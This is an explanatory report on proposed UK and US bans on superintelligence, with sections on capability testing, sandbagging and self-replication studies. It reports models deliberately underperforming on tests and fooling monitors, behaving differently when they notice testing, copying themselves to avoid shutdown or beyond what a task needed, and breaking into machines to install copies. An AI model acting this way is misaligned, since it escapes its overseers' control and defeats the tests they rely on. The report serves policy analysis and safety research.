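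| Accelerants | Research goals that would make a superintelligence much more likely; the minister must list automated AI research | Nobody may intentionally work on them |

ControlAI lists four skills: breaking into computer systems; manipulating people into doing serious harm; obtaining enough money to buy equipment, services or staff; and designing or acquiring dangerous technology, from nerve agents to armed robots. Each counts only if the system can do it independently. A system counts as acting independently even if a person supplies a password or follows its orders, as long as nobody meaningfully controls the important steps.

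A developer commits the main offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or make one easier to develop, or by acting with "reckless disregard" for the risk of doing so. The draft treats deliberately improving a listed skill as an example of the intentional offence. Recklessness requires a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate a superintelligence. The developer must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or have gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

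Suppose a company trains a new version of its coding assistant without meaning to make it better at hacking. Tests after training show that it can break into 40 of 100 practice networks, up from 10. The prosecution would proceed as follows:

1. An expert testifies that the rise from 10 networks to 40 is a material improvement in a listed skill.
2. The court must then presume that the company's work carried a substantial risk of facilitating a superintelligence.
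3. The prosecutor shows that the company ignored the risk, or that a reasonable developer would have stopped.
4. If the company skipped a relevant precaution, such as filtering hacking manuals out of its training data, the omission is enough to prove recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Under the presumption, the prosecutor has to show a change in test results, rather than that a superintelligence existed or was close, which experts might dispute.

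The draft also depends heavily on the word "material". It treats an improvement as material if a qualified expert would consider it "a meaningful increase", but "meaningful" is also vague, and this definition applies only to the section on precautions. The sections that create the main offence use "material improvement" without defining it. Ministers may prescribe tests and thresholds, but these would be evidence, not conclusive proof.

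The draft also does not state what an improvement is measured against. The coding assistant could be compared with an earlier version, but a start-up's first model can only be compared with its untrained state, when it had no hacking ability. Under a literal reading, the ability it gains in training could be a material improvement even if a dozen models already on the market were better at hacking. A comparison with the best existing model would spare the start-up, but it would also let a careless laboratory reach the frontier without triggering the presumption.

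It is also unclear whether a company may challenge the presumption of substantial risk. The rule about skipped precautions applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but the presumption includes no such words. A defence lawyer would argue that every presumption in criminal law is open to challenge, and a prosecutor would reply that the drafters could have included the same words here but did not. If the presumption cannot be challenged, a court would have to treat the developer of a harmless chess program that unexpectedly improved at hacking as having risked the nation's security, and the developer could escape conviction only by showing that it had behaved reasonably.

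The draft also contains plain errors. For example, the clause that sets fines for ignoring precautions cites the subsection on the minister's duty to review those precautions, instead of the one that creates the offence, two subsections later.

An individual who commits the main offence faces up to life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with £10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million for each further day. Courts must also order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of models, data, code and hardware relevant to the crime. Intentional work on automated AI research carries the same penalties as building a superintelligence.

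Employees could face charges along with their employer, because the draft treats anybody partly responsible for another's offence as having committed it too. They can defend themselves by showing that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known they were contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected an offence and stayed would fail the second condition. Ministers would have to set up protection for whistleblowers and a scheme for reporting accidents without fear of prosecution.

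The minister could also order a developer to stop work, without proving any crime, by issuing an emergency direction. The minister would have to reasonably believe that a listed skill was approaching a level that put national security at risk. Each direction could last up to six months, and the minister could renew it after explaining the reasons to Parliament. This power may matter more than the prison sentences to a regulator who has to act within days, because it does not depend on the definition of superintelligence. However, the minister alone would judge whether a skill was approaching a dangerous level, and that level is not defined.

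Sanders and Casar's blunter bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill defines such a characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The six include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call reports that they also include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions.

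Reckless violations of the US bill would be crimes too. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call "the corporate death penalty". The main difference from the British draft is that the US bill would make it illegal to possess an existing model that can hack. The UK offences concern what developers do next, so a company could keep such a model provided that it didn't improve the model's hacking ability.

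### Lawful work within reach of the bans

Offences that apply early will catch some people who have no interest in superintelligence. In Britain, firms that build AI to test their clients' security would be the most exposed. Their products break into networks with as little human help as possible, and the firms are paid to make them better at it. The draft treats this as an activity designed to facilitate superintelligence, punishable by up to life imprisonment. It also rules out the defences that the work was meant to be beneficial or that it was part of research for another purpose.

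The skill of acquiring money includes independently controlling "revenue-generating activity" on a scale sufficient to buy services or staff, so it would cover a system that runs a successful trading fund as well as one that steals. The definition of dangerous technology includes vehicles and robots capable of causing physical harm, so an engineering firm could be at legal risk if its AI designed delivery drones without close supervision. The draft defines manipulation more narrowly, as the ability to induce actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, and excludes opinions and other conduct protected by the right to free expression.

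The ban could also restrict safety research. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers often give it better tools or train it further on the task, which can increase the skill they are measuring. The draft empowers government inspectors to test systems but contains no general exemption for outside researchers. It also binds the Crown, so ministries would have to obey the same prohibitions.

ControlAI would require ministers to keep the burden of their precautions proportionate to the risk, and to publish the threat each precaution addresses, how it is supposed to work and why it goes no further than necessary. Ministers would have to review this assessment at least every six months. But the proportionality requirement applies only to the precautions, not to the separate rule against deliberately improving a listed skill, which is the rule that would cover the security firm.

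A drafter could protect the security firm by licensing tests on networks whose owners have consented, or by making the skill an offence only above a stated level. Both changes would weaken the ban, because a program that learns to break into consenting banks can also break into others, and companies would have a reason to stop just below the stated level.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the US bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories already have. The magazine cites a press release in which the bill's sponsors stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both as forbidden characteristics. The argument is convincing because the sponsors described the danger and the forbidden trait in almost the same words, although a politician's press release would not prove a criminal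 charge, and a company could dispute how much of its research AI automates.

This may be what they intend. Sanders has compared AI development with driving towards a cliff, and the bill would immediately pause all work on advanced systems. But Casar told reporters the bill would not stop all AI, and he was enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. The rule on weapons could hinder those breakthroughs. A model that predicts which molecules will harm human cells can help make drugs safer, but it can also help design poisons. A university that kept a copy for drug research would therefore possess a system with a forbidden characteristic, and a charity that paid for the work might also break the law, since funding is an offence too. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that some developers could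 repair a system and keep it, but in drug research the dangerous capability may be the same as the useful one.

### Who could end a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that could be lifted after broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. Neither of the two bills includes that condition. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the US prohibition as permanent, and ControlAI's draft has no clause for lifting the ban.

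The US bill sets a condition for ending its temporary pause on advanced AI, but the condition doesn't depend on consensus. Stan reports that the pause covers systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, the figure the EU uses to presume systemic risk, and lasts until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. An administration could shorten the pause by hiring quickly and writing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty. Staffing is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of whether AI has become safer.

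Sanders came closest to adopting the Statement's conditions in another bill. In March 2026 he introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which would halt the construction of data centres for AI. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement, including both conditions, in its findings. But the operative clause lets Congress decide when to end the halt. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the halt would last until Congress passed comprehensive legislation to ensure Americans' safety and prosperity that also "expressly terminates the moratorium". This last requirement is useful because, without it, companies could claim that the latest AI law had ensured safety and prosperity, and a judge would have to decide whether it had.

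A drafter who wanted to keep the Statement's conditions would first need a way to certify a scientific consensus. If a council of experts did this, as Finke considered, governments would presumably choose members likely to give the answer they wanted. A survey would be harder to manipulate this way, but someone would have to decide which scientists to include. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build superintelligence, and excluding them would lose much of the relevant expertise.

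The survey would also need a rule for handling researchers who don't reply. Suppose the certifier asks 2,000 researchers whether superintelligence can go ahead safely, 500 reply, and 450 say yes. That is 90% of the replies but only 22.5% of the people asked. A statute could require a high response rate as well as a high level of agreement, but opponents of lifting the ban could then keep it in force by not answering.

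Counting opinions may be the wrong approach. A certifier could instead require the kind of proof that the Beijing signatories wanted from developers, and ask whether independent reviewers had checked it and found no error. This standard would be stricter and less ambiguous than a survey, if anyone can define "safe" for a system more intelligent than its examiners.

The UK draft would make it harder to collect evidence that a superintelligence could be controlled. When deciding whether a developer was reckless, a court would have to consider only precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence, not those meant to manage its risks once it exists. Inventing a reliable off switch would not help a laboratory on that question, though a judge might take it into account in sentencing. This makes sense if the aim is to stop companies from excusing dangerous work by pointing to their safety teams,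 but the evidence would then have to come from weaker systems, from theory or from abroad.

Somebody would have to decide what counts as "strong" public buy-in. Britain voted to leave the European Union by 52% to 48% in 2016, which had great consequences but didn't show strong agreement. The United States has no national referendum, so a certifier there would have to rely on polls or on votes in Congress. The drafter would also have to choose whether support must be shown only once or must continue. With a one-off test, the companies could carry on even if public support for development fell from 70% on the day the ban ended to 40% two years later.

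Neither country's public can consent for the rest of the world, which would share any catastrophe. The UK draft requires ministers to seek a worldwide ban, and the US bill makes seeking one American policy. If this led to a treaty, it would need its own rule for ending the ban, and states would have to choose between letting a majority of governments lift it for everyone and giving each government a veto.

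Making the ban permanent avoids these questions on paper, but neither Parliament nor Congress can bind its successors, so "permanent" means until a later legislature repeals the law. Elected politicians would then decide when the ban ends, with no duty to consult scientists or wait for public support. A permanent ban may be easier to end than a conditional one, since a government with a majority could repeal it quickly without having to explain whether any conditions had been met. Supporters of superintelligence would, however, have to win a vote to lift a permanent ban. If a ban instead lifted automatically when its conditions were met, opponents might have to win a vote to keep it.

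Permanence also changes the incentives of companies and governments. A developer that expects the ban to end when it can demonstrate safety has a motive to fund safety research and to keep its team and computers ready. The research is useful to governments, but a rival state might see the preparations as a plan to break out of the agreement. A permanent ban weakens the motive for both.

A ban would also have to keep its meaning for decades. The US bill compares AI with human performance, but people increasingly use AI in their work. If the standard is a person using the best AI tools the law allows, it rises every year, and a system that would be illegal today might become lawful without any vote. If the standard is a person working without AI, a court in 2050 may struggle to find professionals who still work that way.

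## Testing whether a line has been crossed

To enforce a law that forbids an ability, inspectors have to find out whether a particular model has it. They give the model tasks that require the ability and clear the model if it fails them.

### How a capability test runs

Suppose inspectors want to know whether a model can break into a computer network by itself. They build a practice network and choose a goal that is easy to verify, such as reading a file on a locked server. They connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it type commands, see the results and keep notes. The attempt ends when the model reads the file, stops or runs out of time. The inspectors then reset the network and start again.

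The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. It normally gives each model ten attempts at each task, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For hacking tasks, AISI also records how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of these tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. In early 2023, the best models succeeded about half the time on hacking tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could do the same on tasks that take an expert over an hour.

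The way testers count attempts can greatly change a score. Some benchmarks treat a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. A model with a 7% chance per attempt would solve the task about half the time, because 1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.52. This method suits dangers for which one success is enough, but a reader who mistook the result for a per-attempt success rate would badly overestimate the model's reliability.

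Refusals also affect test results. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to break into a practice computer and install a working AI model there. It refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12, which is 15% of all the runs but 33% of those in which it tried. A regulator enforcing a ban on a capability needs the higher figure, while the lower one is more relevant to a ban on behaviour.

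The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They can reword the instructions, add tools, improve the scaffold or train the model further (fine-tuning). *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. Another team gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An inspector who relied on the original score would have underestimated what the model could do.

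Scaffolds may be becoming less important. AISI found that the best ones raised success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024, but that the advantage had since shrunk. It could not tell whether this trend would last. In an early report on autonomous AI agents, METR expected that fine-tuning could make existing models much more competent at copying themselves, even if the training did not target that skill.

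### Why a failure proves so little

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. A success shows that the model can do at least that much, but after a failure testers have no principled way to know whether they got the most out of the model. It might have succeeded with more training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with it. It might also pick up a missing skill from material it reads while working. In their view, more thorough testing cannot remove this limit as long as testers judge abilities by observed behaviour.

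They make a partial exception for misuse. If the danger comes from people, testers don't have to find everything a model can do, because they only have to be better than those people at getting it to do harm. A developer can give testers advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune it. Those advantages disappear if somebody steals the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the developer publishes them. They also don't help much against a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no tester has discovered.

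Some upper bounds on a system's abilities can be established without a test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early text model that cannot process sound because its developers did not build it to. For less obvious cases, the paper proposes that developers map the component skills a disaster would require, set tasks for each skill and convert the results into probabilities. This shows regulators which tasks the developer is relying on the system to fail. But the probabilities depend on these tests, so they are too low if the testers elicited the system's abilities poorly. According to the paper, it also becomes harder to argue that a system is safe because it lacks equipment as systems become more autonomous, since a capable system might obtain the equipment itself.

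Researchers have since tried making tests easier than the real task, because a model that fails the easier version is unlikely to succeed at the real one. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) used practice devices that could be entered without a login. They treat their results as an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). This is a reasonable way to allow for defences that the test left out, but the bound could still be too low if elicitation was weak, since a better scaffold could raise the score on the easy test as well.

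Air and colleagues ran the same test on stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI to learn how good open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, might become at copying themselves. The result is useful as a forecast, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what people could get existing open-weight models to do. AISI acknowledges that its own tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

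### What 100 failures allow

Even if the elicitation were perfect, chance would limit what a regulator could conclude. Suppose a model fails a task 100 times out of 100. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

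*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.03

The model could still succeed about 3% of the time. If customers or criminals made 10,000 similar attempts, up to about 300 could succeed. For larger tests, dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives a quick estimate of how often the model could still succeed.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate at 95% confidence | Expected successes in 10,000 more attempts, at most |
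|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Ten attempts are enough to compare models across a large set of tasks, but too few to rule out a rare catastrophe. The number of attempts a regulator needs depends on how often people will use the model and how much harm one success would do. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, even 30,000 failed attempts might not be enough.

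These limits apply only to the model, task and tools in the test. Air and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through their copying test, and it failed in all 85 runs in which it didn't refuse. By the formula above, its true success rate in that set-up was probably below about 3.5%. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-5.1, succeeded in 12 of 36 runs. The calculation for GPT-5.1 may have been correct, but a regulator could not have used it to predict GPT-5.4's result. A single model's success rate can also rise sharply when somebody improves its scaffold, as GPT-4 Turbo's did when it went from 5% to 71%.

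### Models that notice tests or underperform

All this assumes that the model is performing as well as it can. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging." A model might sandbag because somebody told it to, or because it inferred that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it.

AISI confirmed that some models, when instructed to, can do badly on dangerous tasks while still performing normally on harmless ones, and that they can be subtle enough to fool automated monitors. AISI tested two ways of detecting this deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging. One monitor read the models' answers and written reasoning, and another looked for signs of sandbagging in the models' internal activity. Checking internal activity worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task. The monitors that read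 text sometimes mistook genuine errors for deliberate ones, and models make more genuine errors on hard tasks.

There is much less evidence that models sandbag without being told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found none in which a model wrote about intending to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed that it was being tested and behaved differently. The search covered only what models wrote, so it would have missed a model that underperformed without writing about it. AISI's report covers only models released up to October 2025.

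*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Three co-authors independently rated how well each study measured what it set out to measure, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They judged the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. For situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, they chose "weakly implausible", because the best study found evidence against it and the two studies that supported it could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. A more generous scoring standard could have changed this rating to "weakly plausible".

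The two lead authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, and this adds some credibility to their restraint. But the models they covered are more than a year old, and GPT-5.1's failures were out of date after four months. The evidence justifies regulators in checking for sandbagging in every important test, but not in assuming that every failure is faked.

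Fine-tuning is a partial remedy, because training a model on correct solutions may reveal a skill it had been hiding. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known tasks, but point out that nobody can supply examples of skills humans don't have, such as finding an entirely new kind of security flaw.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and believe that a real situation is a test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told its Claude models they were in a simulated environment with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left the environment connected. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was testing them without the extra safeguards it puts on its public models, which is good practice for measuring ability but makes a failure to isolate the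 test environment more dangerous.

### Fudan and RepliBench disagree about replication

Autonomous replication is the red line that researchers have tested most thoroughly. It is also among the easier to define, yet two groups that tested for it within a few months of each other reached opposite conclusions.

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems could copy themselves. The systems were built around Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The team chose open-weight models partly because a system that depends on a company's remote server cannot make an independent copy of itself. They told each system to copy itself on the machine where it was running and did not intervene. A trial counted as a success only if the copy worked the same way as the original,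 kept running and was separate from it.

The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five of ten, and neither ever refused. In three of its trials, the Llama system misidentified what a working copy required. In one failed trial, one of the two systems shut down the program it was running on. The true success rates are uncertain with so few trials (a 95% interval for the Llama system runs from about 19% to 81%), but this hardly affects the main claim, because a single success is enough to show that a system has the ability.

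OpenAI and Google had reported that their generally stronger models could not replicate themselves. The Fudan team followed the companies' approach but improved the scaffold by adding more planning steps. Better elicitation may explain part of the difference in results, although the tasks were not identical.

Critics mostly object that the Fudan task was too easy. The researchers supplied the computer, the model's files and the instruction to replicate. In an early version of the experiment, the systems copied themselves to a second machine, but the researchers had connected it to the first and it had no defences. The paper also reports that a system used replication to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had added code that warned it of the shutdown and told it to copy itself first.

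RepliBench, which AISI introduced in 2025, is more demanding, but it tests the parts of replication separately. It divides replication into four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping the copy running. The benchmark has 20 groups of tasks, including buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups when a task counted as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

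AISI has tracked progress on 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. AISI concluded that models were acquiring some of the necessary skills but would probably fail in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

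Good scores on components are compatible with this conclusion. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time if the stages were independent and it had one attempt at each. Real systems can often try again, which would improve their chances, but each failure could also alert a defender.

The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because Fudan tested the copying step on a prepared machine, while AISI tested whether a model could also get hold of the resources and survive. The Fudan team argues that testing components can miss an ability that already exists. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), describes its experiment as the first end-to-end test and repeats the claim that systems have crossed the line. Uuk and colleagues rated the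 evidence on replication "speculative" because the two studies they weighed pointed in opposite directions. That was a fair reading of models from before mid-2025, but later tests have combined more of the steps.

### Where the replication line stands now

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory objected that earlier researchers had simply told models to replicate. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, they instead asked 21 models to keep an online service running on a simulated business network. One way to handle heavy demand was to start more copies of the service, which also meant more copies of the model behind it. More than half of the models made more copies than the job needed.

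In the test with changing demand, Qwen2.5 72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials. Qwen made 66 copies in total and exceeded the number needed in every trial, while Claude made 20 and never made more than it needed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the success rate is a poor measure of risk. But Claude, which looked the most careful when judged by excess copies, still copied itself in every trial after the researchers told the models not to use the network's resources. The experiment also differs considerably from the escape that most people fear, because the models had permission to manage the service, and human engineers often add spare capacity too. In February 2026, the same laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added a harder scenario, in which an automatic process keeps shutting copies down.

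In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the most complete test, which required models to break into a computer before they could copy anything onto it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded in 2 of 36. Some much smaller open-weight models also succeeded, including Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48 runs.

Opus 4.6 did not copy itself in the runs behind the headline figure of 81%. Its weights are on Anthropic's servers, so it installed a Qwen model that the researchers had provided. Under the Beijing statement, creating another system counts as replication only if the new system is of similar or greater ability, and the Qwen model succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model is a clearer case because it copied its own weights. (Parameters are the individual numbers that make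 up the weights.) In one demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next machine. A person typed one instruction at the start, and nobody intervened afterwards.

Outside experts were less impressed. Each target computer had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion steps. He was more worried about criminals using these agents than about models escaping by themselves. Experts also said that moving files this large, over 100 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model, would attract attention on a monitored network.

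Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic studied whether smaller models could avoid the need for large computers. In October 2026 they reported that a model with 9 billion parameters had got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a separate experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in a closed network of simulated television boxes in four of five trials. They roughly estimate that smaller models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if past trends continue.

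The conditions were very favourable. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that the researchers had removed some security steps. GLM-5.2 also directed the copying from a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, said that the experiment involved no self-replication and that its designers had set it up to succeed. He is right that GLM-5.2 did not move itself onto the devices. When the researchers ran a model on real television boxes, they had to split it across 15 of them, and it produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so a 400-token reply would take about 17 minutes.

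| Test | What the testers supplied | What the AI system did | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 | Prepared machine, model files, instruction to copy | Started a working copy of itself | 9 of 10 trials |
| RepliBench, 2025 | Simplified tasks, set separately | Completed individual steps | Over 60% on 11 tasks |
| Shanghai, 2025 | A service to manage, with no instruction to copy | Often made more copies than necessary | Over half of 21 models |
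| Palisade, 2026 | Insecure targets, instruction to break in and copy | Broke in and installed a working model | 29 of 36 with another model's weights; 16 of 48 with its own |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Simulated devices that required no login, separate server | Spread across eight machines | 4 of 5 trials |

Whether an AI system has crossed the red line on self-replication depends on how the line is worded. The Beijing scientists would forbid a system that can copy itself without human "approval and assistance". Palisade's Qwen model had approval but did the work alone, so on a literal reading it crossed that line. It could be argued that setting up insecure targets was a kind of assistance, but testers always have to set something up, and if that counts, no laboratory test could ever show a violation. Palisade's test falls outside the Global Call's example, which covers only replication without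 explicit human authorisation, because Palisade authorised the copying.

There is still little evidence that models try to replicate when nobody has asked them to. AISI had found none by late 2025. Air and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which models that expected to be replaced sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server, but researchers had invented those situations. Models can now clearly replicate against weak defences, but nobody has shown that they can do it against strong ones, or survive for long afterwards while people try to remove them.

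Air and colleagues trace how Anthropic and OpenAI gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies as models got better at it. Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. The Fudan researchers had presented replication as a line the whole industry agreed on.

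### What a regulator could do

Barnett and Thiergart say that test results can indicate the latest point at which somebody must act. A regulator who cannot measure a model's maximum ability can therefore set a safety margin and act before the model reaches the forbidden level. The margin has to be wider than it might seem. In the Palisade test, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 16% with Opus 4.5 to 81% with Opus 4.6, released three months later. If the law had forbidden models that succeed half the time and set a warning level at 25%, the regulator would have received no warning before Opus 4.6 crossed the line, but Opus 4.5 would have triggered a warning level of 10%. The regulator should base the margin on the largest jump between recent models and add an allowance for better scaffolds after release.

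Triggers set at component skills can give an earlier warning. One Qwen model with 35 billion parameters took full control of the target computer in 36% of its runs but never completed a copy. Its same-sized successor took control in 81% and completed a copy in 13%. A trigger for breaking in would have caught the first model, which a rule based only on finished copies would have passed. Zhou and Freeman similarly report that small models can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them.

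The drawback of component triggers is that many of these skills are used in ordinary work. An assistant that rents a server for its owner has done one of the RepliBench tasks. If the trigger were a high score on any component, it would apply to most leading models and soon mean little. The regulator could instead watch the stages at which models still fail, such as keeping a copy running, and respond to progress there with further tests and tighter security before considering a ban. Barnett and Thiergart's warning also applies here, since a component skill and the full ability may arrive together, leaving no time to respond.

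No test can prove that an ability is absent, so the Beijing signatories' demand for proof from developers would, taken literally, forbid every advanced model. A workable rule would have to specify how much evidence is enough. It might require that independent testers fail in 1,000 attempts to elicit the ability, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, after a fixed period of fine-tuning and with the best scaffold available. The developer would also have to report its checks for sandbagging. The result would support an upper limit of about 0.3% on the model's success rate per attempt under those conditions, and would no longer apply once the developer added new tools or a better scaffold appeared.

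A developer that failed such a test, or expected to, could concede that its model has the ability and try to show that its safeguards would stop the model from using it. Inspectors would then test the safeguards by attacking them. This is a weaker guarantee than the one proposed in the Beijing text, but testers can examine it.

Uuk and colleagues want regulators to fund more realistic tests and incident reporting after release. They also acknowledge that tests can only be so realistic, because researchers cannot responsibly release a self-copying system on the internet to see how far it gets. For the most dangerous abilities, regulators will have to act on laboratory evidence, and incident reports may come too late to help.

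The standard should be highest for developers that plan to publish their weights. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model on its own servers can withdraw or restrict it. Nobody can withdraw the Qwen model that copied itself across three continents, because people may already have downloaded it, and any better method of eliciting abilities will work on those copies too.

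## The line on AI systems improving AI

The Beijing statement forbids self-improvement in the same red line as copying, but self-improvement happens gradually. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. In its first years, people wrote the code themselves, and then they began pasting snippets from chatbots into their editors. From 2025 AI agents edited whole files, and agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Claude began helping to improve Claude at some point during these stages, but nobody could say exactly when. A later Claude might design and train its own successor. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and does not consider it inevitable.

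The Beijing line covers a system that can improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", even if its developer calls the improved model a new system. The rule therefore depends on what counts as approval and assistance, which becomes harder to define as people do less of the work.

### The UK draft's test of approval

ControlAI's draft of the UK superintelligence bill makes a much more detailed attempt. It would make it a crime to work intentionally on automated AI research, which it defines as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to do a substantial part of AI research and development. It lists six kinds of activity:

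- choosing or refining hypotheses, model designs, training methods and experiments
- designing, building, training, testing or optimising AI systems or their components
- collecting or generating data or training signals to improve AI
- designing feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms
- running research or engineering projects from start to finish
- designing, testing or making hardware intended mainly for AI

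A system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage". An AI system could therefore propose every idea in a laboratory without counting as materially autonomous, as long as a person approved each idea before work on it began.

Suppose a researcher tells an agent on Monday to raise a model's mathematics score, and gives it computing power until Friday. The agent tries 200 training methods and combines the best three. On Friday the researcher reads a summary and adds the result to the next model. A person set the objective, but nobody approved the methods before the agent used them. A laboratory that set out to build such agents would therefore seem to have committed the offence. Its lawyers could argue that the whole week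 was one stage and that Monday's instruction approved in advance any methods the agent chose. The draft does not define a stage or rule out open-ended approval.

It also does not require the person to think before approving. For skills such as hacking, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The section on automated research has no such wording, so an employee who clicked "approve" on 300 plans an hour might satisfy it. A drafter could add the phrase to that section and require the approver to understand the plan and record what they checked.

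The definition may also cover the long-standing practice of leaving a program running overnight to try thousands of training settings and keep the best. The draft counts any system as AI if it can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, so a sophisticated search program could qualify, and no one approves each setting it tries.

### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic publishes more than most companies about its use of AI to build AI. In June 2026 Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that an October securities filing put the share at over 90%, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

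These figures exaggerate the effect on research. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, includes a guess that engineers might become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code.

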